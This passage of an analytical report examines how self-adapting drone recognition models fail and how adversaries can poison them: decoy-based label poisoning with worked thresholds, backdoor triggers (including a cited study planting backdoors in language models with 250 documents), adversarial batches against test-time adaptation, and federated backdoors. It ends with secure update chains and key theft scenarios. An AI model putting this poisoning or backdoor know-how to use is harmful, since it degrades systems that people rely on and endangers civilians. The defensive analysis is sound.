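One common safeguard uses two copies of the model. The "student" learns from labels supplied by the "teacher", and the teacher slowly averages in the student's weights. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this mostly delays the problem. At each step, the teacher's new weights are usually 99.9% of its old weights plus 0.1% of the student's. The original model's direct share in the teacher is 0.999^n after *n* steps, or about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their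 errors.

The table compares the accuracy of fixed and adapting models. The first three rows come from Sójka and colleagues, who froze the teacher as a safeguard. The last row comes from Press and colleagues, who tested Tent and, as a safeguard, a related method that returned to the original model every 1,000 steps.

| Test | No adaptation | Adapting | Adapting with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of image damage, once | 18.0% | 27.3% | 28.8% |
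| The same sequence, 20 times | 18.0% | 7.9% | 31.3% |
| Continually changing damage | 16.8% | 1.6% | 27.2% |
| Continually changing damage, easier | 34.1% | 3.9% | 49.3% |

A short trial would miss this collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran Tent and two related methods for 256 batches and saw none. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across 75 combinations of type and severity of image damage. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones such as light fog, where the model was already at least 90% accurate without adaptation. A drone using these methods might therefore gain the most accuracy in bad weather and lose a little on clear days.

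Returning to the original model limits the damage, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that a full reset also discards everything useful the model has learned. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, reset the model when its predictions began to drift, instead of at fixed intervals, and gained 2 to 3 points of accuracy. In a war, a reset also brings back the version the enemy may already have studied, with the same weaknesses.

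Tent learns from batches of images because a model can lower its uncertainty about a single image just by giving all the probability to its first guess. Video may still provide too little varied data. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 64 frames covers about two seconds and may show the same field 64 times.

Careful filtering leaves even less to learn from. EATA, one of the methods Guha Majumdar and Saha tested, ignores uncertain and repetitive images. Its results differed by only 0.09 points on average from those obtained by recomputing normalization statistics alone, so the filter had stopped almost all the other learning.

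Unbalanced data can push a model toward predicting only a few classes. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested a model on a stream in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images. When the model learned quickly, its average error was 86.8%. Pushing its recent labels toward an even spread of classes cut that to 48.1%. When it learned slowly, the same correction raised the error slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%. Battlefield video is probably even more unbalanced, with long stretches of empty ground and a few seconds of tanks.

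**Forgetting.** A model can lose old skills even when its training labels are correct. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports tests in which robot models learned ten handling tasks in sequence from human demonstrations. In one set of tasks, Pi0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points as the model learned later ones. The elastic penalty reduced that loss only to 61 points. For a second model, GR00T, the loss was 75 points without the penalty and 77 with it.

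Mixing in old examples worked far better. When the researchers kept a fifth of each earlier task's data and trained on it alongside the new task, both models lost almost nothing. With only 2% of the data, these large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, and smaller models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. The smaller models' results may be the better guide for cheap drones, which have little room for a large network or an archive of old images.

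A penalty for moving away from the original weights can help more when the model changes only a few weights. In one of Press and colleagues' harder tests, EATA reached 35.4% accuracy with this penalty and 1.1% without it, while the fixed model reached 17.3%.

Two drones that leave the factory with the same model will adapt differently and end up with different versions of it, because they will see different images, or the same ones in a different order. Press and colleagues tested the effect of order by presenting 15 kinds of image damage in ten different sequences. The fixed model scored 18.0% every time. Tent, an adapting method, averaged 15.6% with a spread of 3.5 points either way, and another adapting method averaged 12.4% with a spread of 7.7. With regular resets, the average was 46.5% and the spread was 0.15 points.

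The differences can be much larger. In Amar and Lindenbaum's fast-learning test, two of three runs with the same settings collapsed. In a fleet, one crew might correctly report that the software works well on its drone while another correctly reports that it is useless on theirs.

Divergence could bring the advantage of a mixed fleet, but all the drones inherit the original model's weaknesses, and nothing in these methods specifically removes them. The drawbacks for the force are clearer. Testing one drone no longer tests the others. To reproduce a fault, an engineer needs the exact weights the drone had at that moment, which were probably destroyed with the drone if it was an attack drone.

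## How an adversary can mislead a system that learns

A system that learns in the field can learn the wrong thing by itself, but an enemy can also cause this by corrupting the data it learns from, which is called poisoning. Battlefield data are especially vulnerable to poisoning because the enemy decides much of what the cameras see. An enemy tank crew, for example, chooses where to park, what to pile on the turret and how many plywood decoys to leave in the next field.

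An enemy can plant false examples in the data engineers use for offline retraining, where people have days or weeks to notice them. The enemy can also stage events to mislead a system that learns on the device, and the resulting change may take effect before anyone reviews it.

### What armies have done so far

There is no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning the data a fielded weapon learns from. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an army that discovered such an attack would probably keep it secret, and a poisoned model can look like one that performs badly for ordinary reasons.

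Armies deceive finished systems. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported in November on mannequins in Russian trenches. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes foam and wooden drones that look like an armed Shahed on radar, and cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms Russia launched. These decoys use up interceptors whether or not anyone retrains a model on them. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and founded a company that develops decoys, but he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

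Chinese doctrine explicitly covers poisoning. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports that the People's Liberation Army wants to slip corrupted examples into an opponent's data, and that a 2024 study by its researchers lists planting backdoors. In the exercise the article describes, decoys again fooled a finished system. Decoy guns drew fire from a force with AI-assisted targeting, which exposed that force's own guns.

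Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to use data poisoning against China and Russia. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues that using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest.

The closest wartime parallel involves chatbots. In *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*, Mukhina (2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's drone commander that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles to make them repeat Kremlin narratives as fact. If he is right, Russia is poisoning systems it has no access to, by planting fake articles in the sources they use.

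### How few false examples are enough

Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. It then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) distinguishes artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of an image, from semantic ones, which can appear without an attacker adding them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to produce this behavior, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.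 The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models.

The likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learned about the trigger. A bigger archive of war footage may therefore offer little protection against a backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

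*CIS-BA* (2025) planted a trigger in an object detector, which is closer to a drone camera's software than a language model is. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which a camera can see without digital editing. The attack's success leveled off once poisoned images exceeded 0.9% of the training set, while ordinary detection stayed stable. In a small training set of 10,000 images, 0.9% would be 90 images.

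The attackers in these experiments could add examples to the training set and label them wrongly. Enemy soldiers at the front can control what a drone films but not how Ukrainian staff label the footage, so planting such a backdoor would take an insider, a hacked labeling contractor or a doctored public dataset.

### Decoys that teach a model to ignore tanks

An enemy without access to the labels can still poison the training data by placing decoys in the field. Suppose a retrained model recognizes tanks covered in tires. The enemy builds wooden tanks, covers them in tires and leaves them in the open. Drones hit them, crews report that the targets were plywood, and labelers correctly mark the images as decoys. After the next retraining, the model ignores most things that look like a tank under tires, and the enemy brings up real tanks covered the same way.

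Every label in this example is true, and the model has correctly learned that most such objects are fake. The enemy gains an advantage by later changing the mix of real and fake objects.

How many decoy images this takes depends on how well the camera can tell the two apart. Let *R* be the number of training images of real tanks with tires and *D* the number of decoy images. Let *L* be how many times more likely a real tank is than a decoy to produce the image in question. If the model's confidence matches the frequencies in its training data, then

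P(tank) = L × R / (L × R + D)

The model ignores the tank when its confidence falls below the threshold *t*, which happens when D > L × R × (1 − t)/t. The table gives the share of the enlarged dataset that decoys must exceed for this to happen. It assumes 100,000 training images before the decoys are added, including 1,000 of real tanks with tires.

| How well the camera separates them | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
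|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*L* = 1) | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Slightly (*L* = 5) | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Fairly well (*L* = 20) | 16.7% | 44.4% |

In the worst case, decoys need to make up only about 1% of the data to mislead the system, although they then account for half of all the images that look like a tank under tires. That share is realistic if half of Russia's swarms really were decoys.

The attack needs the fewest decoy images while the disguise is new. If the team releases a new version trained on only 50 images of real tanks in that disguise, the adversary can undo what the system learned, at a threshold of 0.5, with 51 decoy images, or about 0.05% of the data. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures that many images of one wooden tank in under two seconds. The team can respond by limiting how many images it keeps of each object. With a limit of 20, the adversary needs 50 separate decoys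 to supply 1,000 images, but the team also discards most of its footage of real tanks.

Adding a second sensor, such as a heat sensor, raises *L* if the wooden tanks have no warm engine. Lowering the threshold also makes the attack harder, but it causes more false alarms and more strikes on wooden tanks.

An enemy could also teach a model that tractors are tanks. It might do this to make its opponent waste ammunition, and the resulting strikes would harm people driving tractors.

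### False experience on the device

Many test-time adaptation methods recompute normalization statistics from a whole batch of images, so each image affects the model's answers for the others. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this by putting specially computed images in batches of 200 to make the model give one untouched image a wrong label of their choice. On degraded photographs from 1,000 classes, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each of the six methods tested. On a simpler ten-class set, ten images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and it took 40 to exceed 80%.

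The attacker in that study knew the model's current weights and could see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. An enemy at the front could get the original weights from a captured drone if it broke the encryption. It couldn't get the current weights of a drone that has been adapting in flight, or see the other images in the batch.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated such attacks with less access. Their attacker knew the original model but saw only the live model's answers to the attacker's own images. The table gives error rates on other people's images in a ten-class test, with the worst result from seven attacks.

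| Method | No attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent, which simply makes the model more confident | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights slowly and compares altered copies of each image | 16.5% | 18.3% |

Without an attack, Tent made less than half as many errors as the fixed model, but under attack it made far more than the fixed model did. In a harder test with 1,000 classes, however, Tent's error rate under attack was 78%, still slightly below the fixed model's 82%. Whether adaptation is worth the risk therefore depends partly on how badly the fixed model performs in the conditions it faces.

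A front-line enemy usually can't see a drone's outputs, but an attack can work without them. When Su and colleagues computed their malicious images from the original model alone, one version of the attack raised Tent's error to 63% in the ten-class test.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) planted a hidden trigger in a model during adaptation. Their attacker had no access to the training data, knew only the original model, and contributed some of the images in each batch. The model gave other images that carried the trigger the attacker's chosen label around 90% of the time. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator watching for a sudden surge of "clutter" labels would see nothing unusual.

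All three teams edited images digitally, pixel by pixel. An enemy would have to produce the same effect with physical objects, seen through a moving camera in changing light, and digital patterns often become much less effective when printed. But video gives the enemy an advantage over these experiments, because a painted panel beside a tank could stay in view for a whole two-second batch and appear in every frame instead of 5% of them.

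Continual training also lets an attacker damage a chosen old skill by corrupting the data for a new task. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on handwritten digits, using models with the elastic penalty, which is meant to protect old skills. A military equivalent would be corrupted data about tires that makes a drone worse at recognizing trucks. The drone couldn't easily detect the loss because it would no longer have the old images. *PACOL* (2023) found that wrong labels do significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training, and developed a stealthier attack that leaves the labels unchanged.

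### Hidden triggers in a fleet that learns together

In federated learning, each drone shares only its weight changes, so a single corrupted drone can affect all the others without anyone seeing its training data. *TASER* (2026), a study of drone swarms, describes two ways attackers avoid detection. They can hide a backdoor in weights that the main task hardly uses, or make the malicious change resemble a legitimate one. Defenses that look for unusual changes have trouble detecting either.

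In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), a particular position reading triggered a backdoor in vehicles that learned together. The defense could detect the attack only after it had continued for a while. Removing the attacker may not help, because the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes backdoors that keep working after the attacker has left.

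The attacker must control a trusted member of the fleet, such as a captured drone whose keys still work. This is harder than building a wooden decoy tank, but plausible in a war where both sides lose drones every day. Without such access, an enemy can only stage false scenes for uncompromised drones to observe.

### What each defense stops and what it costs

**Checking where data came from** protects against forged files and doctored outside datasets, but not against decoys, because a video of a wooden tank is a genuine recording from a trusted drone. A strict rule would also exclude much of the open-source, commercial and foreign data that Conti notes the United States relies on.

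**Filtering the data** is meant to find backdoors. *RPP* (2026) compares many filters, including activation clustering, which caught 97.8% of the poisoned samples in a simple attack and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. Against Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels correct, it caught 9.3% and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the clean samples. In a set of 100,000 images with 900 poisoned ones, it would miss about 20 poisoned images and discard about 2,800 clean ones in the simple attack. With Narcissus, it would miss about 816 and discard about 26,000. Another filter, ASSET, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus samples but only 52.9% of those from a different attack.

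Some filters need clean examples for comparison. *SCR* (2026) uses 30 trusted images per class by default. Collecting that many is easy for ordinary tanks but may be difficult for a disguise that appeared yesterday.

**A trusted test before any change takes effect** can catch a model that decoys have misled. If the test set contains real tanks with tires, a model that has learned to ignore such tanks will fail. The images must come from a separate, verified source, or they will carry the same bias as the training data. With 400 such images and a true detection rate of 90%, chance typically moves the score by about 1.5 points, so a five-point drop stands out. The same drop could be chance with only 50 images, where the score typically moves by about 4 points. A drone that processes 30 images a second could run the 400-image test in 13 seconds, but an enemy who captured the drone might learn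 from the stored images which disguises the force already knows. The test would miss most backdoors because its images wouldn't contain the trigger.

When people label the new images, the model no longer trains on its own mistakes, but labeling 10,000 images at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. People will also mislabel a decoy that fools them and miss a poisoned image whose label is correct.

**Limiting how far one update can move the model** defends against sudden manipulation. Wu and colleagues combined the statistics from the current batch with those from the original training. Giving the original statistics a weight of 60% barely reduced accuracy. Combined with a model trained to resist small image changes, this cut the success rate of an attack using 20 malicious images from 100% to about 20%, though more malicious images could raise it again. A fleet that learns together can similarly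 cap the size of each drone's contribution. If 100 drones count equally, an attacker who controls one has 1% of the influence. However, the first honest drone to meet a new disguise is also limited to 1%, and its unusual report may look just like an attack.

*MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch average with the median, which is less affected by a few extreme images. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against this method.

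**Learning more slowly and rejecting doubtful images** gave the best results when Su and colleagues tested defenses against two attacks. They added the defenses to a simple method one at a time and measured its error under each attack. One attack used images that made the model confidently wrong, and the other used images that made it uncertain.

| Defenses | Confident mistakes | Uncertain images |
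|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also compare altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Nguyen and Nguyen show how an attacker can respond to defenses. Their malicious images made the model more confident than normal images did, so skipping uncertain images didn't protect it. Slow averaging in CoTTA cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images raised it again to about 41%.

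Slow averaging also delays useful learning. At the usual rate of 0.1% per step, with one step per 64 frames of video, a drone would adapt only about 34% of the way to a lasting change during a 15-minute flight.

### Fast learners are easy to mislead

A small calculation shows why a system that learns faster is easier to mislead. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a tank-shaped object covered with tires is a real tank. With each new sighting, it updates the estimate, giving the sighting a weight of *a* and the old estimate a weight of 1 − *a*. The system attacks when the estimate is above 0.5.

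An estimate that starts at 0.1 needs a run of real tanks to rise above 0.5, and one that starts at 0.9 needs a run of decoys to fall below it. Either change takes six sightings in a row when *a* = 0.1, 59 when *a* = 0.01, and 588 when *a* = 0.001. The counts match because the rule updates the estimate in the same way whether a sighting is genuine or staged. Slow learning only delays a patient enemy, because if decoys stay well above half of all sightings, the estimate eventually falls below 0.5 at any learning speed.

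In Su and colleagues' test, CoTTA was more accurate than Tent without an attack and much harder to mislead, which makes the conflict between adapting quickly and resisting attack look milder. However, the test used long streams of images, which gave a system that adapts slowly time to catch up. It would have much less time to adapt to a disguise that appears for three days.

A force can keep its system from learning as readily from faked evidence as from real evidence only by giving more weight to evidence that is expensive to fake. It might let the system learn only from sightings confirmed by a thermal camera, a ground patrol or the wreckage after a strike. If one real tank in ten is confirmed this way, learning takes ten times as many sightings. But the enemy then has to fake the confirmation too, and a wooden tank with a convincing engine fire costs more than one covered in old tires.

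## How an update reaches a drone securely

An enemy who controls the update channel doesn't need poisoning, because it can install its own model or block a good one. The channel includes all the people, servers, keys, links and cables through which software reaches a drone, and a force that updates weekly relies on them each time. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* is a list of threats from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It points out that every update lets somebody else run code on the device. Little can be done if an attacker takes over a party that the device trusts.

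### How a digital signature works

A drone has to check by itself whether a file is genuine. It does this with a digital signature, which relies on two matching numbers called keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and puts the public key on every drone.

To sign a file, the maker's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, using a formula whose result changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. It combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The drone calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that fingerprint. In practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one, so an enemy who reads the public key from a captured drone can't forge a signature.

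Some small devices use a check that takes less computation, called a message authentication code, in which the sender and the device share one secret key. Anyone with that key can make valid codes as well as check them. If a whole fleet shares the key, an enemy who extracts it from one captured drone can forge updates for all the others.

A valid signature means that someone with the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. The file may still be faulty or out of date.

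### From build server to running drone

Suppose a team has retrained its model to recognize tanks with tires on them and wants to replace the version that misses them. The new version goes through eight steps to reach the drone, and an attacker can interfere with each in a different way.

1. **Build.** A server combines code, model and settings into one file, called an image. An attacker here can add malicious code before anyone signs the image. The IETF gives the example of malware on a developer's computer that waits for a new release and inserts its own code. The drones will accept the result because the signature is genuine.

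2. **Sign.** A person or an automatic service signs the image. An attacker may not need to steal the key. Even if the key never leaves a tamper-resistant device, whoever takes over a server that can request signatures from that device can request them too.

3. **Store.** The image goes to a server for download. An attacker there can delete images or offer old ones, but can't alter a signed image without the drones noticing. In the design that Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, describes, developers can't upload to this server or start an update themselves. They hand the image to the device's operator, who decides whether to release it.

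4. **Send.** The image travels by radio, cable or memory card. An attacker can block it, delay it, read it if nobody encrypted it, or answer every request with an old signed image.

5. **Check.** The drone verifies the signature, the version number and whether the image is meant for its type of hardware. An attacker who controls the checking program can make it approve anything. Swapping the file between the check and the installation also works, though this usually takes physical access.

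6. **Install.** The drone writes the image to its storage. If an attacker cuts the power halfway through, a badly designed drone may never start again.

7. **Start.** Secure start-up, usually called secure boot, repeats the signature check whenever the drone is switched on. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture runs first and checks the next program, which checks the one after it, until the flight software and the model are running. If a check fails, the chain stops. Without secure start-up, someone who has the drone for five minutes can replace software that passed every earlier check. An attacker who controls the first program controls everything after it.

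8. **Report back.** The drone reports which version it runs. An attacker who can forge this report can hide the fact that a drone still has the old model.

### Dividing trust among several keys

In a simple system, one key signs everything, and whoever steals it can send any software to any drone within reach. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for limiting that damage. Work on it began in 2009, building on Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel's discovery of security flaws in all the popular programs that install software on Linux computers. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

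- **Root** signs the list of keys that devices should trust for the other roles. Every device leaves the factory with Root's public keys.
- **Targets** signs the fingerprint and size of each file that devices may install.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the current versions of all the Targets lists, so that a device can tell which belong together.
- **Timestamp** signs a short-lived statement of which Snapshot is the latest.

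People keep the Root and Targets keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe, where nobody can steal them over a network. The Timestamp key has to stay online because a server uses it automatically, perhaps once a day. TUF therefore gives it very little power. A role can also require several signatures. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests that if eight administrators hold Root keys, at least five should have to sign.

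| Attack | What the enemy does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged software | Sends a model of its own | Targets has not signed the model's fingerprint |
| Rollback | Sends the old, genuinely signed model that misses tanks with tires | The drone refuses version numbers lower than those it has already seen |
| Freeze | Keeps telling the drone that the old model is the latest | The Timestamp statement expires |
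| Mix-and-match | Combines a new model with old code that can't run it properly | The drone accepts only lists that appear in the same Snapshot |

An enemy who can cut the link can always carry out a freeze by blocking downloads, but the drone will notice that its last Timestamp statement has expired and can alert the crew.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. The standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced carmakers to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and surviving a break-in. Tailoring requires a server that signs instructions on demand, so its keys must be online, where a hacker can steal them.

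Uptane avoids this choice by using two servers. The Image repository holds every approved image, and people sign its lists of images with offline keys. The Director looks up each vehicle in an inventory and uses online keys to sign a list of what that vehicle should install. A vehicle's main computer installs an image only if both servers' signed lists include it. In a drone force, the Image repository could hold twenty approved models, and the Director could assign the thermal ones only to drones with thermal cameras.

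Processors too weak for all these checks may check only the Director's signature. An attacker who stole the Director's key and had access to the vehicle's internal wiring could install anything on them. These processors also have no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key, as Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* acknowledges. Many of the cheapest drone parts would probably have these limits.

### What a thief can do with one stolen key

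Suppose a company supplies recognition models to a force that uses Uptane. The force has authorized the company's keys to sign only those models. Uptane's guide recommends giving each supplier at least two keys, either of which can sign, in case one is lost. A thief copies one of the company's keys from an engineer's laptop.

The thief trains a model that ignores tanks with tires on them, signs it, and sends it to a drone over a hijacked radio link. The signature is valid, but the drone rejects the file because the Director has not listed its fingerprint.

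The thief therefore has to get the model into the Image repository, which accepts uploads only from authorized users. If the same laptop held the company's login, the upload succeeds. If the force has set the Director to send each supplier's newest model to every drone automatically, the doctored model then goes out as a routine update. Testing by the force before release will expose it, provided the test set includes tanks with tires.

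The thief can't replace the flight control software or another company's models, because the stolen key doesn't cover them. However, some common model file formats can also contain program code, which could bypass this limit, so a force should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers.

Once the force learns of the theft, it signs a new list without the stolen key. Drones that receive the list will refuse the thief's files. Drones in crates or behind enemy jamming will keep trusting the key until the new list arrives or the old one expires. Uptane recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, because it is hard to confirm that a hacked computer has accepted a remote update.

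The damage would be different with other keys:

| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The only key of a simple system | Install anything on any drone within reach |
| One supplier's key | Sign that supplier's files, but not order drones to install them |
| All of the Director's online keys | Withhold updates, or combine genuine versions that don't work together |
| One Root key, where five must sign | Nothing |
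| Five Root keys | Replace all the other keys on that server |

### Internet standards for small devices

TUF and Uptane organize servers and keys. The IETF's Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group deals mainly with what a small device, such as a sensor, should do when an update arrives. The core of its work is a signed packing list called a manifest, which Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) define in a June draft, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*. According to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, the draft was still waiting for publication in September because the editors had not received another document it refers to.

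A manifest contains the image's fingerprint, a sequence number, the type of device the image is for and a list of simple commands such as "copy", "compare" and "run". The device checks the manifest's signature, confirms that the update applies to it, fetches the image, installs it and verifies the result. When it next starts, it verifies the image again before loading and running it. If the power fails partway through, the device must be able to resume the process or repeat it safely.

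Checking the device type matters more in a drone force than in most fleets. The IETF warns that a genuine update for one type of device can disable another type if the same party signs updates for both. A ministry that signs updates for fifty types of drone with one key creates that risk, so each drone has to check that an update is meant for its type, as well as checking the signature.

SUIT protects the update file rather than the connection that carries it. The file can therefore travel over an untrusted radio relay, borrowed server or memory card, which could at worst fail to deliver it. This protection would also let a brigade broadcast one signed file to a depot of mixed drones, and those it wasn't meant for would ignore it.

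A device can also require signatures from several parties with different rights. The IETF describes a device that installs software only if both the software's author and the network's operator have approved it. A drone could require signatures from both the company that trained the model and the ministry that tested it, so the laptop thief would also have needed the ministry's key.

### Returning to an old version when the enemy wants the same thing

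New software sometimes fails, and a drone that can't start is worse than one that misses tanks with tires. Two-slot installation guards against this. Suppose the drone runs version 6 from slot A:

1. It writes version 7 to slot B while version 6 stays intact.
2. It checks version 7's fingerprint and signature.
3. It restarts from slot B on a trial basis.
4. If version 7 works, the drone keeps it. If version 7 crashes, or fails to reset a countdown called a watchdog timer, the drone restarts from slot A.

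Keeping two copies of the software takes twice the storage. A memory card has plenty, but a flight controller with 2 MB can't hold two copies of a 1.5 MB program. It could instead keep a small recovery program that can only receive an update. The automatic check is also crude, because a model that starts normally and then recognizes nothing passes it.

The larger difficulty is that the enemy would like to restore version 6, which can't recognize tanks with tires on them. Drones must refuse it for security, but they also need to keep it in case the newer version fails. Under the SUIT draft, a device must reject any manifest with a lower sequence number than its current one, but it may go back to the previous version if the newest one fails. Moran and colleagues add that it may be better for the most protected parts of a processor to stop than to go back to an older version.

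One way to reconcile the two aims is for the drone to raise its minimum version and erase version 6 only after version 7 has worked reliably, for instance over three test flights. The enemy can still exploit the automatic return to version 6 by making version 7 crash, but only during the trial.

Another way is to use a counter that rises only when a new version fixes a dangerous flaw. Uptane gives each image a release counter, and a device rejects an image with a lower counter than its current image but accepts one with an equal counter. Suppose versions 7, 8 and 9 recognize the disguised tanks but version 6 does not. The force gives the three later versions the same counter, so it can move drones back and forth among them, and leaves version 6 with a lower one.

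If version 7 turns out to miss trucks, and the force decides that this is worse than missing disguised tanks, engineers can sign the contents of version 6 again and issue them as version 8. Drones accept it because its version number is higher. The enemy can't do this without the signing keys. But going back this way takes a full update, which has to reach every drone again.

Version numbers don't fully protect a drone that has missed several releases. If a drone comes out of its crate with version 3 while the rest of the fleet runs version 9, an enemy can offer it version 6, which passes the version check because it is newer than version 3. The IETF's remedy is to give updates an expiry date, or to show the user the date and ask for confirmation.

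An expiry date works only if the drone's clock is right. A Raspberry Pi 4 has no battery to keep time while switched off. If the drone then sets its clock from satellite navigation, an enemy who fakes satellite signals could turn the clock back and make an expired update look valid. A signed time message from the workshop's laptop would be safer.

### Jammed links, memory cards and volunteer code

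Short expiry times require a good connection. Uptane's guide suggests that the Director's lists expire after about a day, which suits a car with cell service. Under that limit, a brigade cut off for a week would have to reject every memory card prepared before it lost contact. With a 30-day limit the cards would keep working, but an enemy who intercepted the updates could hide four weekly releases before the list expired. Whichever limit the force chooses, an expired list should block only installation. If it also blocked flight, the enemy could ground drones by jamming their updates.

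When a workshop updates drones by cable or card, the signature travels with the file, as it does when a carmaker mails USB sticks to its customers in one of Uptane's examples. But the workshop's laptop connects to every drone in the unit. If it is infected, it can install anything on drones that don't check signatures themselves, while it can only withhold updates from the others or offer them old ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises drone operators to use dedicated, hardened computers for downloading and managing firmware, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *How Federal Cyber Guidance Is Shaping the UAS/C-UAS Market*. Uptane forbids wireless updates for processors that don't check updates at all, so the security of these parts depends partly on controlling who can enter the workshop.

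**Volunteer firmware** is hard to combine with secure start-up. Because ArduPilot is open source, a programmer in a brigade can rewrite part of it overnight to get around a new jammer. But a drone that runs only software signed with the factory's key will reject the fix. If the brigade turns the check off, the drone will accept the enemy's software too. The force could instead put its own key on the drone and authorize the volunteers to sign only the part they work on, as it does with suppliers. The volunteers would then have to guard a key and sign every release, which would slow their fixes somewhat.

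Commercial drones have the opposite problem, because the maker may hold the only key and the unit can't inspect or change what it installs. The IETF counts a manufacturer's update as a threat if it removes a feature the owner depends on, even if the signature is genuine.

When there are many suppliers, the Director's inventory also has to record which model, code and hardware belong together on each drone. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of production, such an inventory would gain about 12,500 drones a day, and most would be destroyed within weeks of being entered.

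### Drones captured with their keys and models

Uptane and the IETF's threat list both exclude attacks by someone who physically has the device. That is reasonable for cars and thermostats, but on a battlefield the enemy collects crashed drones every day, so a force has to plan for these attacks separately.

Signing a model doesn't stop someone who obtains it from reading it. According to Uptane, an attacker may want to compare two software images to see what the newer one fixed. Encryption prevents this as long as the enemy doesn't have the key.

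If every drone shares one decryption key, an enemy who captures a single drone can decrypt all future updates until the force has replaced that key everywhere. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss. The force can encrypt the model once with a random key, then encrypt that short key separately for each drone. For a 50 MB model and 1,000 drones, the encrypted keys add well under 1 MB, while encrypting the whole model for each drone would produce 50 GB of files. When a drone is lost, the force chooses a new random key for the next release and doesn't encrypt it for that drone.

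Leaving a lost drone off the list also prevents the enemy from posing as that drone to request the next model. Crews would have to report each loss promptly, or the force could remove every one-way drone from the list automatically at launch.

Giving each drone its own key doesn't protect the model if the enemy extracts it from one captured drone, because other drones carry the same model. Whether the enemy can extract it depends on where the drone stored its key. Better processors have a protected area that can use a key without revealing it. On a cheap computer without one, the enemy may find the key on the same memory card as the encrypted model. Encrypting the card as well adds little protection if the drone has to start without human help, because it must then store that key too.

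A crew could load the key into working memory just before takeoff. This memory is erased when the power goes off, so a drone that lost power in a crash would no longer hold the key. However, a computer restart in midair would also erase the key, and the drone could no longer use its model.

Even if the encryption is perfect, an enemy who captures a drone may still be able to run it and show it test pictures to see what fools it. Encryption can lengthen the mapping time, because testing pictures one by one is slower than calculating a disguise from the model's weights, but it doesn't stop the enemy from searching for one.

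### What US guidance requires

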